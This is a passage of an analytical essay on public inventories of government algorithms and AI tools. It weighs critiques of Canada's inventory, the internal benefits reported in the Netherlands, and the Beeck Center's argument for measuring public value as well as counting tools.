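They could also reply that an inventory does not have to do everything. Canada's directive on automated decisions already requires impact assessments and a way to challenge decisions. But readers need to be able to find the assessments. Scassa recommends that inventory entries link to them, which would be an easy improvement. Links would not help where assessments are missing, and Das and colleagues cite a study of 303 automated tools in which only 4% had a public government assessment. Some of the 303 may not have needed one, so 4% is not a compliance rate, but most of the tools had no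 public government assessment to link to.

"Visibility without contestability" is therefore a fair description of the first version. It describes inventories in general less well, because the British form already includes questions about human review and appeals.

### Benefits inside government

Officials may get more from an inventory than the public does. Scassa expects Canada's inventory to help departments avoid duplicated work and share ideas. Arriagada and Garrido suggest that inventories could keep governments from paying several times for the same tool, but this idea did not come from the interviews, and they give no example of a government saving money this way.

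Merging duplicate systems also may not save money. If five departments have bought similar chatbots, merging them might save on licences but cost more in moving data and retraining staff. Even then, the government could use the inventory to negotiate one price with a large supplier such as Microsoft.

There is better evidence that writing entries makes organisations examine their own systems. The Dutch competition regulator reported that the national inventory had prompted it to update and expand its internal list of algorithms, according to NL Digital Government. Arriagada and Garrido's interviewees also described developers who noticed ethical problems, such as bias, when they had to explain what a tool was for and how it was built. These accounts come from people with an interest in the inventories' success, but the mechanism is believable, because an organisation that has to describe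 who checks a system's output is likely to notice if nobody does.

A private list could provide many of these benefits, as Ontario's internal reports might. Publishing the list also gives outsiders a chance to notice mistakes and lets officials learn from other governments. But it can make officials more guarded. The Dutch regulator, for example, describes some algorithms only in broad terms because companies could use the details to evade its oversight. It presumably keeps fuller descriptions for its own staff.

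### Counting tools or measuring value

The Beeck Center, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a different criticism in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026). It argues that public debate focuses on how much AI governments use and how risky it is, and neglects whether it improves people's experience of government. Eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year, partly because the paperwork is too difficult, yet much of the government's AI is used to look for fraud and other problems. The federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, for instance, uses about 250 AI models and 500 staff to help review four to five million health claims a day.

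The centre's preferred example is Wisconsin, where a state department used AI to shorten the wait for occupational licences. The state issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any previous two-year period. People who started work sooner earned an estimated $54 million in additional wages, a benefit that a count of AI tools would not show.

The general point is right. A fraud model can catch more fraud and still be a failure if it wrongly cuts off many eligible people, and an inventory would list it either way. But the evidence for the federal government's priorities is weaker than it seems. The centre notes that about half of recent federal uses support internal work such as finance, human resources and facilities management, and many of those don't involve monitoring the public. The Wisconsin figures also don't show how much of the increase was due to AI, since the department may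 have received more applications or changed its procedures.

Governments can both count their systems and measure the results. The Beeck Center itself uses the federal inventory to argue that agencies have the wrong priorities, and a government cannot measure the results of a system it doesn't know it has. The inventory could also include those results. Scassa suggests asking whether a system has reduced a backlog, by how much, and whether it has generated complaints. The first version of Canada's inventory includes only expected results. For the Warm Homes checker, the most useful number would be how many eligible households it had turned away.
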